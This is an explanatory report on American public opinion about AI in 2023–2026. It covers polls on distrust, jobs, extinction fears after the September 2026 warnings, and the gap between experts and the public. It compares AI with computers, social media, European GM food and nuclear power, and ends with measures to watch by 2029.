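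Distrust can't be all partisan, because Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think one party handles AI better than the other. Distrust also fits Gallup's longer trend poorly as an explanation for the unease. Trust in businesses' use of AI was somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, but the share who thought AI did more harm than good barely changed.

Distrust affects what people want done about AI, whatever its role in causing unease. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. About eight in ten told the Associated Press-NORC Center that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said this about promoting innovation.

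### Privacy and false information

Fears about privacy and false information are among the most common fears about AI, and they are older than chatbots. In a 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% on privacy, 79% on children's development and 76% on government surveillance. So the 71% who expect AI to make their personal information less secure are probably expressing, in part, a view they already held about technology companies.

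This could explain why so many people were ready to be wary of AI, but it doesn't explain why worry rose. It also doesn't match the age pattern, since older voters were especially likely to mention misinformation in the Change Research survey, while unease has recently risen most steeply among the young. Women were also especially likely to mention it, which may help explain why they are more pessimistic than men.

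### Does knowing more about AI reassure people?

Americans' self-rated knowledge of AI and their pessimism about it have risen together. This trend offers little support for the idea, often suggested by companies and researchers, that the public would worry less if it understood AI better. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), for example, concludes that the public needs to become better informed.

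Self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, since people can feel well informed without being so. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, published in 2025 by the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, combined data from several countries with six further studies. It found that people who knew less about AI when tested were usually more open to using it. They did not think AI was more capable or more ethical than others did, but it seemed more magical to them, especially when it did things that appear to need human qualities. The link between knowing less and being more open to AI was weaker for other kinds of task.

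This result doesn't show that knowledge causes unease, because wanting to use AI is different from thinking it is good for society. It does suggest that teaching people how AI works could make them less eager to use it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) is more relevant to views about society. People who scored well on its knowledge test were more likely than others to see the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is a reason for caution about its choice of questions.

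Evidence from people who work in technology also counts against the idea that ignorance causes worry. YouGov found that 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. In Loakman and Lin's survey, members of the public who worked in technology, but not in AI, did not differ significantly from the rest.

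In one experiment, a short explanation of generative AI softened British readers' reaction to an AI-labelled article, which supports the idea that knowing more about AI reduces unease. But this doesn't mean that an explanation would change what people expect AI to do to jobs or power.

### Why experts are more hopeful

The strongest argument for the knowledge explanation is that AI experts are much more positive than everyone else. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to more than 1,000 authors of AI research and more than 5,000 members of the public, and published the comparison the next year. Stanford HAI summarises the results:

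| Subject | Experts positive (%) | Public positive (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 73 | 23 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 |
| Medical care | 84 | 44 |

The first row is about how people do their jobs, not how many jobs there will be. Experts were also pessimistic on balance about the number of jobs, with 39% expecting fewer and 19% expecting more, but the public was more pessimistic, at 64% and 5%. Both groups thought AI would hurt elections and personal relationships.

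Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who work on AI and 212 who do not, mostly in Europe. Of the AI workers, 46% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 83% of the others. The gap was smaller for AI's future effect, which 51% of the AI workers and 77% of the others expected to be negative. The researchers recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-swapping site. The public sample was far more hostile to AI than respondents to any national poll, so the difference between the groups is more believable than the percentages for either one.

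Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, presumably in many cases because they thought it worthwhile, and many earn a good living from it. Loakman and Lin found a large gap where AI workers' interests were most direct: 31% of them thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, suggests that the company's staff and the American public disagree mainly about AI's future. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. If the public already has a fairly accurate idea of AI's present abilities, explaining them better won't close the gap. Expecting rapid progress doesn't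 guarantee optimism either, since some of the most alarming warnings come from people who have worked at Anthropic.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given similar warnings for years, but this one spread much further. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slowdown, while Trump called the warnings a hoax. If fear of catastrophe causes much of the general unease about AI, that unease should have jumped afterward.

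Testing this requires a poll question asked in the same words before and after, and Quinnipiac had one. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good. At the end of September, the figures were 53% and 34%. With samples of about 1,400, a change of five points or more would probably have shown up, and the small change was towards less pessimism.

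Fear of extinction itself is harder to track, because each pollster asked about it differently:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27 |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | Risk is "almost certain" or "significant" | 37 |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | Risk is at least moderate | 63 |
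| Quinnipiac | September | Very concerned about a threat to human survival | 38 |
| Quinnipiac | September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73 |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | High risk of extinction | 33 |

The Argument's figure comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the Politico figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The share of people choosing the strongest answer was 27% before the warnings and 33% to 38% after them. The difference may be a real increase of several points, or it may come from the wording or from The Argument polling only registered voters. The widely quoted totals of 63% and 73% include people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat".

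YouGov announced in late September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". It had asked how serious the risks were, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life, so the warnings may have made AI seem more dangerous in general without changing what people expected from it at home or at work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Without earlier results for the same question, we can't tell how the warnings affected that worry.

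Many people who think AI could destroy humanity seem to give that risk little weight. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and did put AI among them. Even in September, when the news was full of stories about rogue AI systems, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI acting on its own.

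The timing also counts against this explanation. Worry among young adults had already risen sharply by Gallup's May survey and Pew's June survey, months before Coxon resigned. The September warnings therefore could not have contributed to that increase, although earlier warnings could have.

Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. When Public First asked people to choose between continuing development and pausing because AI is "good enough", 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems.

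### News coverage and the industry's own words

News coverage is the most likely cause of the first big rise in worry. Concern rose in every age group in the months after ChatGPT's release, but only 18% of adults had used it by 2023, so most of the people who became worried can't have been reacting to their own experience with it. The rise among under-30s after 2024 seems different, because most of them now use chatbots and worry did not rise among people over 50 in the same period. Young people may see different news, particularly on social media, but these polls don't measure that.

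In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. The experiments measured reactions soon after people read a few headlines, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of news.

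AI companies supply some of the most alarming messages. In May 2026, nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Some respondents may have agreed only because people tend to agree with survey statements.

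In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful. Since three-quarters of Americans distrust those leaders, many people must think the warnings are sincere and still distrust the people giving them. Hearing that the builders of a technology are afraid of it could easily make someone trust them less.

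### Do people resent AI, or the way companies push it?

MIT Technology Review argued in October 2026 that people are frustrated less by AI itself than by companies' efforts to push it into every part of life (summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Public's Love-Hate Relationship With AI*, 2026). This would explain why use keeps growing while opinion gets worse.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In the Change Research survey, 15% of voters had a favourable view of OpenAI and 46% an unfavourable one, compared with 23% and 34% for ChatGPT. People evidently dislike the company more than its product. Voters who avoided AI often complained that search engines and other services forced it on them. In a February 2026 poll, most Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI (YouGov, 2026).

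Google had the best rating of any technology company in the Change Research survey, with 38% favourable and 25% unfavourable, even though its search summaries were one of the complaints about AI being pushed on people. If pushing AI on people were the main offence, Google should be among the most disliked companies. This test is not decisive, because Google has other popular products that protect its reputation, but people seem to judge a company on much more than whether it forces AI on them.

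Voters also complained about being forced to use AI when they described how they used it. When asked in the same survey about the next five years, they talked about jobs, truth and human skills. Among voters who said AI had already changed their lives, 37% called the change mostly negative and 33% mostly positive. Among those who expected it to change their lives in the next five years, 43% expected a mostly negative change and 25% a mostly positive one. An off switch would remove an unwanted search summary, but it would not protect a truck driver from automation or a voter from a faked video. Being forced to use AI explains much of the irritation with particular products, but rather little of the worry about what AI will do to the country.

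## Comparisons with earlier technologies: will the unease last?

Unease about earlier technologies has had different outcomes. Americans' early fears about computers faded, unease in Europe kept genetically modified food off the shelves, and Americans' use of social media kept growing after they stopped thinking well of it. So far, chatbots look most like social media, while the data centres behind them look more like nuclear power plants, because neighbours and regulators can block them.

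### Three forecasts

Many people in the technology industry expect the unease to fade as AI becomes ordinary. Executives at several leading AI companies told Axios that they considered AI as inevitable as the internet. The commentator Andrew Sharp expects anger about data centres to fade as anger about fracking did. Fracking is a method of extracting oil and gas by breaking rock underground. *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?* (Heer, 2026) quotes Sharp as saying that the fracking companies carried on and their critics "mostly forgot about it".

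Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes the fullest historical case. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, never had more than a few thousand active members in an industry that employed up to a million people. Most of the population gained cheaper cloth and ignored them. The article argues that AI may likewise leave fewer openings for junior lawyers, but will also lower everyone else's legal fees. This predicts only that opponents will lose, and they could lose and still worry. Transformer also concedes that AI threatens professionals, who have far more influence over politics and the media than weavers had. And Britain's gains were slow to reach workers, whose living standards stagnated for about three decades, most of a working life, while profits rose.

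Others expect the unease to last and to restrict AI. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argues that Americans usually greet new technology with optimism, so this backlash is "special". In 2015, for example, 71% told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Krugman blames the companies' own frightening predictions, the forcing of AI on workers and consumers, data centres, and anger at the wealth of technology's owners. He also thinks that taking the industry's money is becoming a liability for politicians. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley have called public pushback a "binding constraint", especially on data centres. The technology journalist Kara Swisher told listeners, "Human beings don't like it," Lichtenberg reports, and she expects consumers to limit AI.

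Some people who take this forecast seriously fear it, while others welcome it. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, warns that fear could hold back AI, as it thinks fear held back nuclear power and genetic engineering, with great harm. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry’s Vietnam?*, suggests that a backlash could change AI for the better.

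The remaining forecast is that people will keep using AI while disliking it. Gallup's Ellyn Maese said in Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) that nobody was about to give up social media or streaming apps because they contained AI. The headline of The Washington Post's *AI is just another technology Americans don’t like but can’t stop using* (2026) sums up the position. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Post that AI's ratings were not that bad compared with Americans' low confidence in big business, Congress and newspapers, according to MIT News. This forecast assumes less than the others, because it requires only that the pattern of the past three years continue.

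### Do fears of new technology always pass?

The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, offers the best-known account of why worries come and go. It describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, and people worry about what it does to society, especially to children.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and leave scientists to find the answers.
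3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology.
4. Before they have results that could guide policy, a newer technology attracts the worry, and the cycle restarts.

In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of using their phones.

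In Orben's account, the evidence never settles whether a fear was justified and the public simply moves on, so a justified worry could fade as easily as a silly one. Even so, people often take stories of past fears as proof that the fears were groundless. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, argues that early concerns prove exaggerated and then inaccurate once most people have adopted a technology. Orben also cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, society depends on it too much to control it easily. If Collingridge is right, unease about AI could fade because people have given up on changing it.

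There are two problems with applying the cycle to AI. Orben's cases mostly concern children's leisure, while the most common fears about AI concern adults' jobs and privacy. The cycle also depends on a newer technology drawing attention away from the old one, but people still worried about social media after AI became the next big worry. In early 2026, 53% of Americans told YouGov that social media had a negative effect on society, compared with 43% for AI.

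A related theory is that familiarity reduces fear. Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* describes a 2025 survey in which Americans split 49% to 49% on whether AI was just the latest in a long line of advances or a new kind of threat. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% saw it as just the latest advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow".

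Unease about generative AI may not fade as more people use it. The gap between users and non-users was 36 points for generative AI, 27 for voice assistants and about 20 for personalised recommendations, which were already in wide use. The gap would shrink like this if each technology's early users were enthusiasts and its later users were more lukewarm, even if using it reassured nobody.

The American trend also counts against the theory that familiarity reduces unease. Wilkins (2026) points out in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* that familiarity and negative feeling have risen together. People under 30 were the most frequent users of generative AI in Gallup's 2025 survey, with 43% using it at least weekly, and their opinion of it has fallen the most since. Kotaku, a video game site, describes a person who compared AI to fast food, bad for you in the long run but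 hard to refuse at three in the morning.

Defenders of the theory can reply that aversion to AI shrank in experiments as the technology spread, and that people can feel familiar with AI without understanding it. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users correctly judged an average of only 49% of 12 statements about it, compared with 48% for all adults.

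### Computers and the internet

Early fears about computers faded, though they were never as widespread as today's fears about AI. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reported answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany, collected for the magazine *Creative Computing*. About 85% agreed that computers would improve education. More than a third thought computers dehumanised society, and about a quarter thought they would take more jobs than they created (Creative Computing, 1976). The respondents chose to take part and a third had some computing background, so the true level of worry was probably higher. Still, a quarter is far below the seven or eight in ten Americans who now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

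In 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a Harris poll in which 60% of Americans thought computers had improved life, while just over half saw a threat to privacy. Soon afterwards, "computerphobia" was a topic in magazines, training manuals and advertisements, according to ArtsJournal. Home computers and then the internet spread anyway. The share of American adults online rose from 14% in 1995 to 87% in 2014, when 76% of users called the internet good for society, according to Next TV's *Pew: 76% See Internet As Positive Force On Society*.

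Young people's wariness of computers may have been short-lived. In Ahl's survey, 54% of students and people aged 20 or under thought computers would improve health care, compared with 79% of other adults. Five years later, younger adults were among the groups that rated computers most highly in the Harris poll. The two surveys differ too much to prove that the same generation changed its mind, but they are a reason not to assume that today's under-30s will stay wary of AI.

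### Social media

In the longest American survey series on communications technology, people's opinion of the technology fell as its use grew. The World Internet Project asks whether such technology has made the world better, worse or neither. *Does the Internet make the world a better place?*, by the project's director, Jeffrey Cole, reports that the share answering "better" fell from 65% in 2000 to 56% in 2009, 51% in 2013 and 41% in 2023. The project changed the examples in its question over time, replacing pagers with social media and tablets, so the fall partly reflects people judging different products. Over roughly the same period, the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to about 70%.

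People grew more attached to the internet even as their opinion of its effect on society fell. Pew found that in 2014, 53% of internet users said they would find it very hard to give up the internet, up from 38% in 2006. By 2018, the share of internet users who called it good for society had dropped to 70%, though 88% still called it good for themselves, according to The Washington Times (2018).

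YouGov's 2026 survey puts AI beside social media, well below older technologies:

| Technology | Positive effect on own life (%) | Positive effect on society (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | 72 | 77 |
| Internet | 72 | 65 |
| Smartphones | 66 | 61 |
| Television | 55 | 56 |
| Social media | 35 | 26 |
| AI | 30 | 29 |

Experience with social media may be one cause of the unease about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told The Atlantic (*The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, 2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners because of how technology has turned out over the last 20 years.

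Berinsky sees a limit to the comparison with social media. People can scroll through posts they don't trust, but a chatbot's answer is of little use to someone who doesn't believe it, according to MIT's *Prof. Adam Berinsky quoted in article on AI in the Washington Post*. Distrust could therefore hold back AI more than it held back social media, at least for medical or legal questions. Distrust matters less when people can check the result themselves, as with a holiday plan or a polite email.

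### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) food is the clearest case of consumer opposition that lasted. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, introduced a labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which sold well and cost less than the ordinary kind. The same year, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef it had called safe, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. In 1998 a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists disputed the claim, but newspapers and environmental groups took up the cause, and in 1999 the big British chains withdrew the purée and removed GM ingredients from their own brands.

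Regulators then made the rejection harder to reverse. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and required labels on food containing them. In 2010 the EU's Eurobarometer survey still found about three opponents of GM food for every supporter. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half did. But European farmers went on feeding imported GM soya to their animals. The meat needs no label, so shoppers who avoided GM food were avoiding only the labelled products.

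Few people could have predicted the mass resistance to biotechnology. Shortly before it began, Bauer (1995) called biotechnology "the great unknown" in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, noting some local resistance but no mass action.

### Nuclear power

Support for nuclear power fell after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 in Pennsylvania and took decades to recover. Bisconti Research (2026), which specialises in polls on the subject, finds that the share of Americans in favour grew from about half in 1983 to about three-quarters. Gallup's figures fluctuate more, with 57% in favour in 1994, an even split in 2001, 62% in favour in 2010, and majority opposition in 2016. By March 2025 support was back up to 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The share who would accept a plant in their own area also rose, from 34%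 in 2001 to 45% in 2026 (Gallup (2026)).

Accidents explain only part of the changes in American support for nuclear power, which is also higher when oil is expensive. In Gallup's polls, supporters still outnumbered opponents for four years after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and a majority opposed nuclear power only once, when fuel was cheap.

The industry's decline also began before the accident. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Public opposition and stricter rules then added to the industry's problems. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power as its main example of how regulation can stop one technology while others advance, citing the lack of new American plants from 1978 to 2023. Utilities kept finishing reactors they had already started, but none begun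 after 1978 opened until 2023. Reason's claim that the antinuclear movement "effectively destroyed" the industry goes too far, since nuclear plants still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. But the recovery in public opinion has so far produced very few new reactors, so a restriction can outlast the hostility that led to it.

### What separated lasting from passing opposition

The table compares the cases on six features that could explain their different outcomes.

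| Feature | Computers and internet | Social media | GM food in Europe | Nuclear power | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible personal benefit | Large | Large | Small | Hard to see | Large for regular users |
| Can people avoid it? | Easily at first | Yes, at a social cost | Yes, with labels | Only by blocking plants | Chatbots yes, built-in AI often no |
| Triggering event | None | Several scandals | Food scares | Reactor accidents | None comparable so far |
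| Organised opponents | Few | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong against data centres |
| Party alignment | Weak | Critics in both parties | Varied by country | Republicans more in favour | Democrats now more worried |
| Retailers and regulators | Promoted it | Mostly allowed it | Withdrew or blocked it | Tightened rules | Firms promote it, some states and towns block data centres |

Personal benefit explains only part of why some consumer products lasted and others didn't. People kept what they found useful and dropped a slightly cheaper GM purée, but Americans have eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s, and those ingredients were no more useful to them than to Europeans. Acceptance differed because shops, regulators and campaigners acted differently in America and Europe, and people trusted them to different degrees.

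Bauer attributes this to differences in the choices that technologies offer. People decide separately whether to buy a computer and what to use it for, so resistance is spread across too many small decisions for a movement to form. A nuclear plant requires a yes or a no, which gives opponents a single decision to organise around. By this reasoning, chatbots should provoke grumbling and data centres should provoke campaigns, and this has happened. GM food was also an individual choice at first, but a handful of supermarkets turned it into a yes-or-no decision by removing it for everyone.

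AI has few equivalents of those supermarkets. Dropping GM ingredients cost grocers little because they did not own the seed companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta decide whether AI appears in search, office software and social media, and they have invested enormous sums in selling it. The closest equivalents are companies that distribute other people's work, such as Deezer, which removes AI songs from its recommendations. A GM-style rejection is therefore more plausible for AI-made music or pictures than for AI as a whole.

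Local governments are in a better position to refuse data centres. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a New York Times analysis in which the pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement against them "bottom up", with politicians following the public. That makes it harder for a party's leaders to call off. The movement could still weaken if Republicans came to see opposition as a Democratic cause, but they haven't yet. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in general.

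Four cases can't show which of six features matters most, especially since we know how each one ended and can pick the features to match. The strongest evidence here is that Europe and America responded differently to the same food, which suggests that institutions mattered more than the product itself.

### Where the comparisons fail

The biggest difference is that AI keeps changing while people form their opinions of it. A tin of GM purée was the same in 1999 as in 1996, so shoppers could get used to it or decide against it. People who got used to a chatbot that answered questions in 2023 are now encountering agents that can read their email and spend their money, and being used to chatbots may not make them comfortable with agents. Computers also changed greatly, from the room-sized machines of Ahl's day to phones, without losing public goodwill, but the change took decades.

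The public also reacted much sooner to AI than to earlier technologies. Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first commercial use of nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after that of computers, and 8 to 10 years after that of biotechnology. Most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Computers and social media had years to become useful before many people turned against them, if they ever did, but AI has had to gain acceptance from people who were already worried.

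A reader's reply to Transformer argues that there is another difference. Workers displaced by printing presses and looms had skills they could use elsewhere, but AI competes with people at the analysis and writing that skilled work depends on, and perhaps at whatever new work they might move into. If that is right, the gains that eventually quieted opposition to earlier machines may not reach the people who lose their jobs. How far it is right depends on what AI will be able to do, which we can't predict from history.

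Sharp cites opposition to fracking as an example of anger that passed, but it also fits a different forecast. The industry grew and the protests died down, but the public was not won over. Heer notes that in Pew's spring 2025 survey, 51% of Americans still opposed expanding fracking and 45% supported it.

### Signs to watch

By 2029 several measures should help to tell the forecasts apart.

| Measure | If the unease fades | If it restricts AI | If dislike lasts and use grows |
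| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited (52% in Pew's 2026 survey) | Below 45% in two surveys running | Above 52% | Near 50% |
| The same among under-30s (55%) | Falls furthest | Keeps rising | Stays high |
| Adults who use chatbots (49%) | Well above 60% | Levels off or falls | Well above 60% |
| New York's one-year pause on large data centres, begun in July 2026 | Lapses quietly | Renewed, and other states copy it | Gives way to rules on who pays |
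| AI features in phones, search and office software | On by default, with few complaints | Off by default, or easy to refuse by law | On by default, with many complaints and few people switching off |

Only repeated questions about attitudes can distinguish fading unease from lasting dislike, since both forecasts include rising use. Gallup's harm-or-good question is a useful second check on Pew's because it is about AI's effects instead of people's feelings. A survey comparing new users with similar people who never started would show more directly whether familiarity reduces this particular fear.

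If opposition is restricting AI, the effects would show up as cancelled projects, higher prices for AI services, or limits on how much each customer can use, and might not appear in opinion polls. Shortages of chips or power could have the same effects, so the reasons that companies and councils give for each cancellation would help identify the cause.

A serious accident or a recession that people blamed on AI could upset any of these forecasts. Otherwise, it would be especially useful to ask about AI what Pew asked about the internet in 2006 and 2014, which was how hard it would be to give up. If a growing share of users said AI would be very hard to give up, while half the country remained more concerned than excited about it, AI would be following the path of social media.
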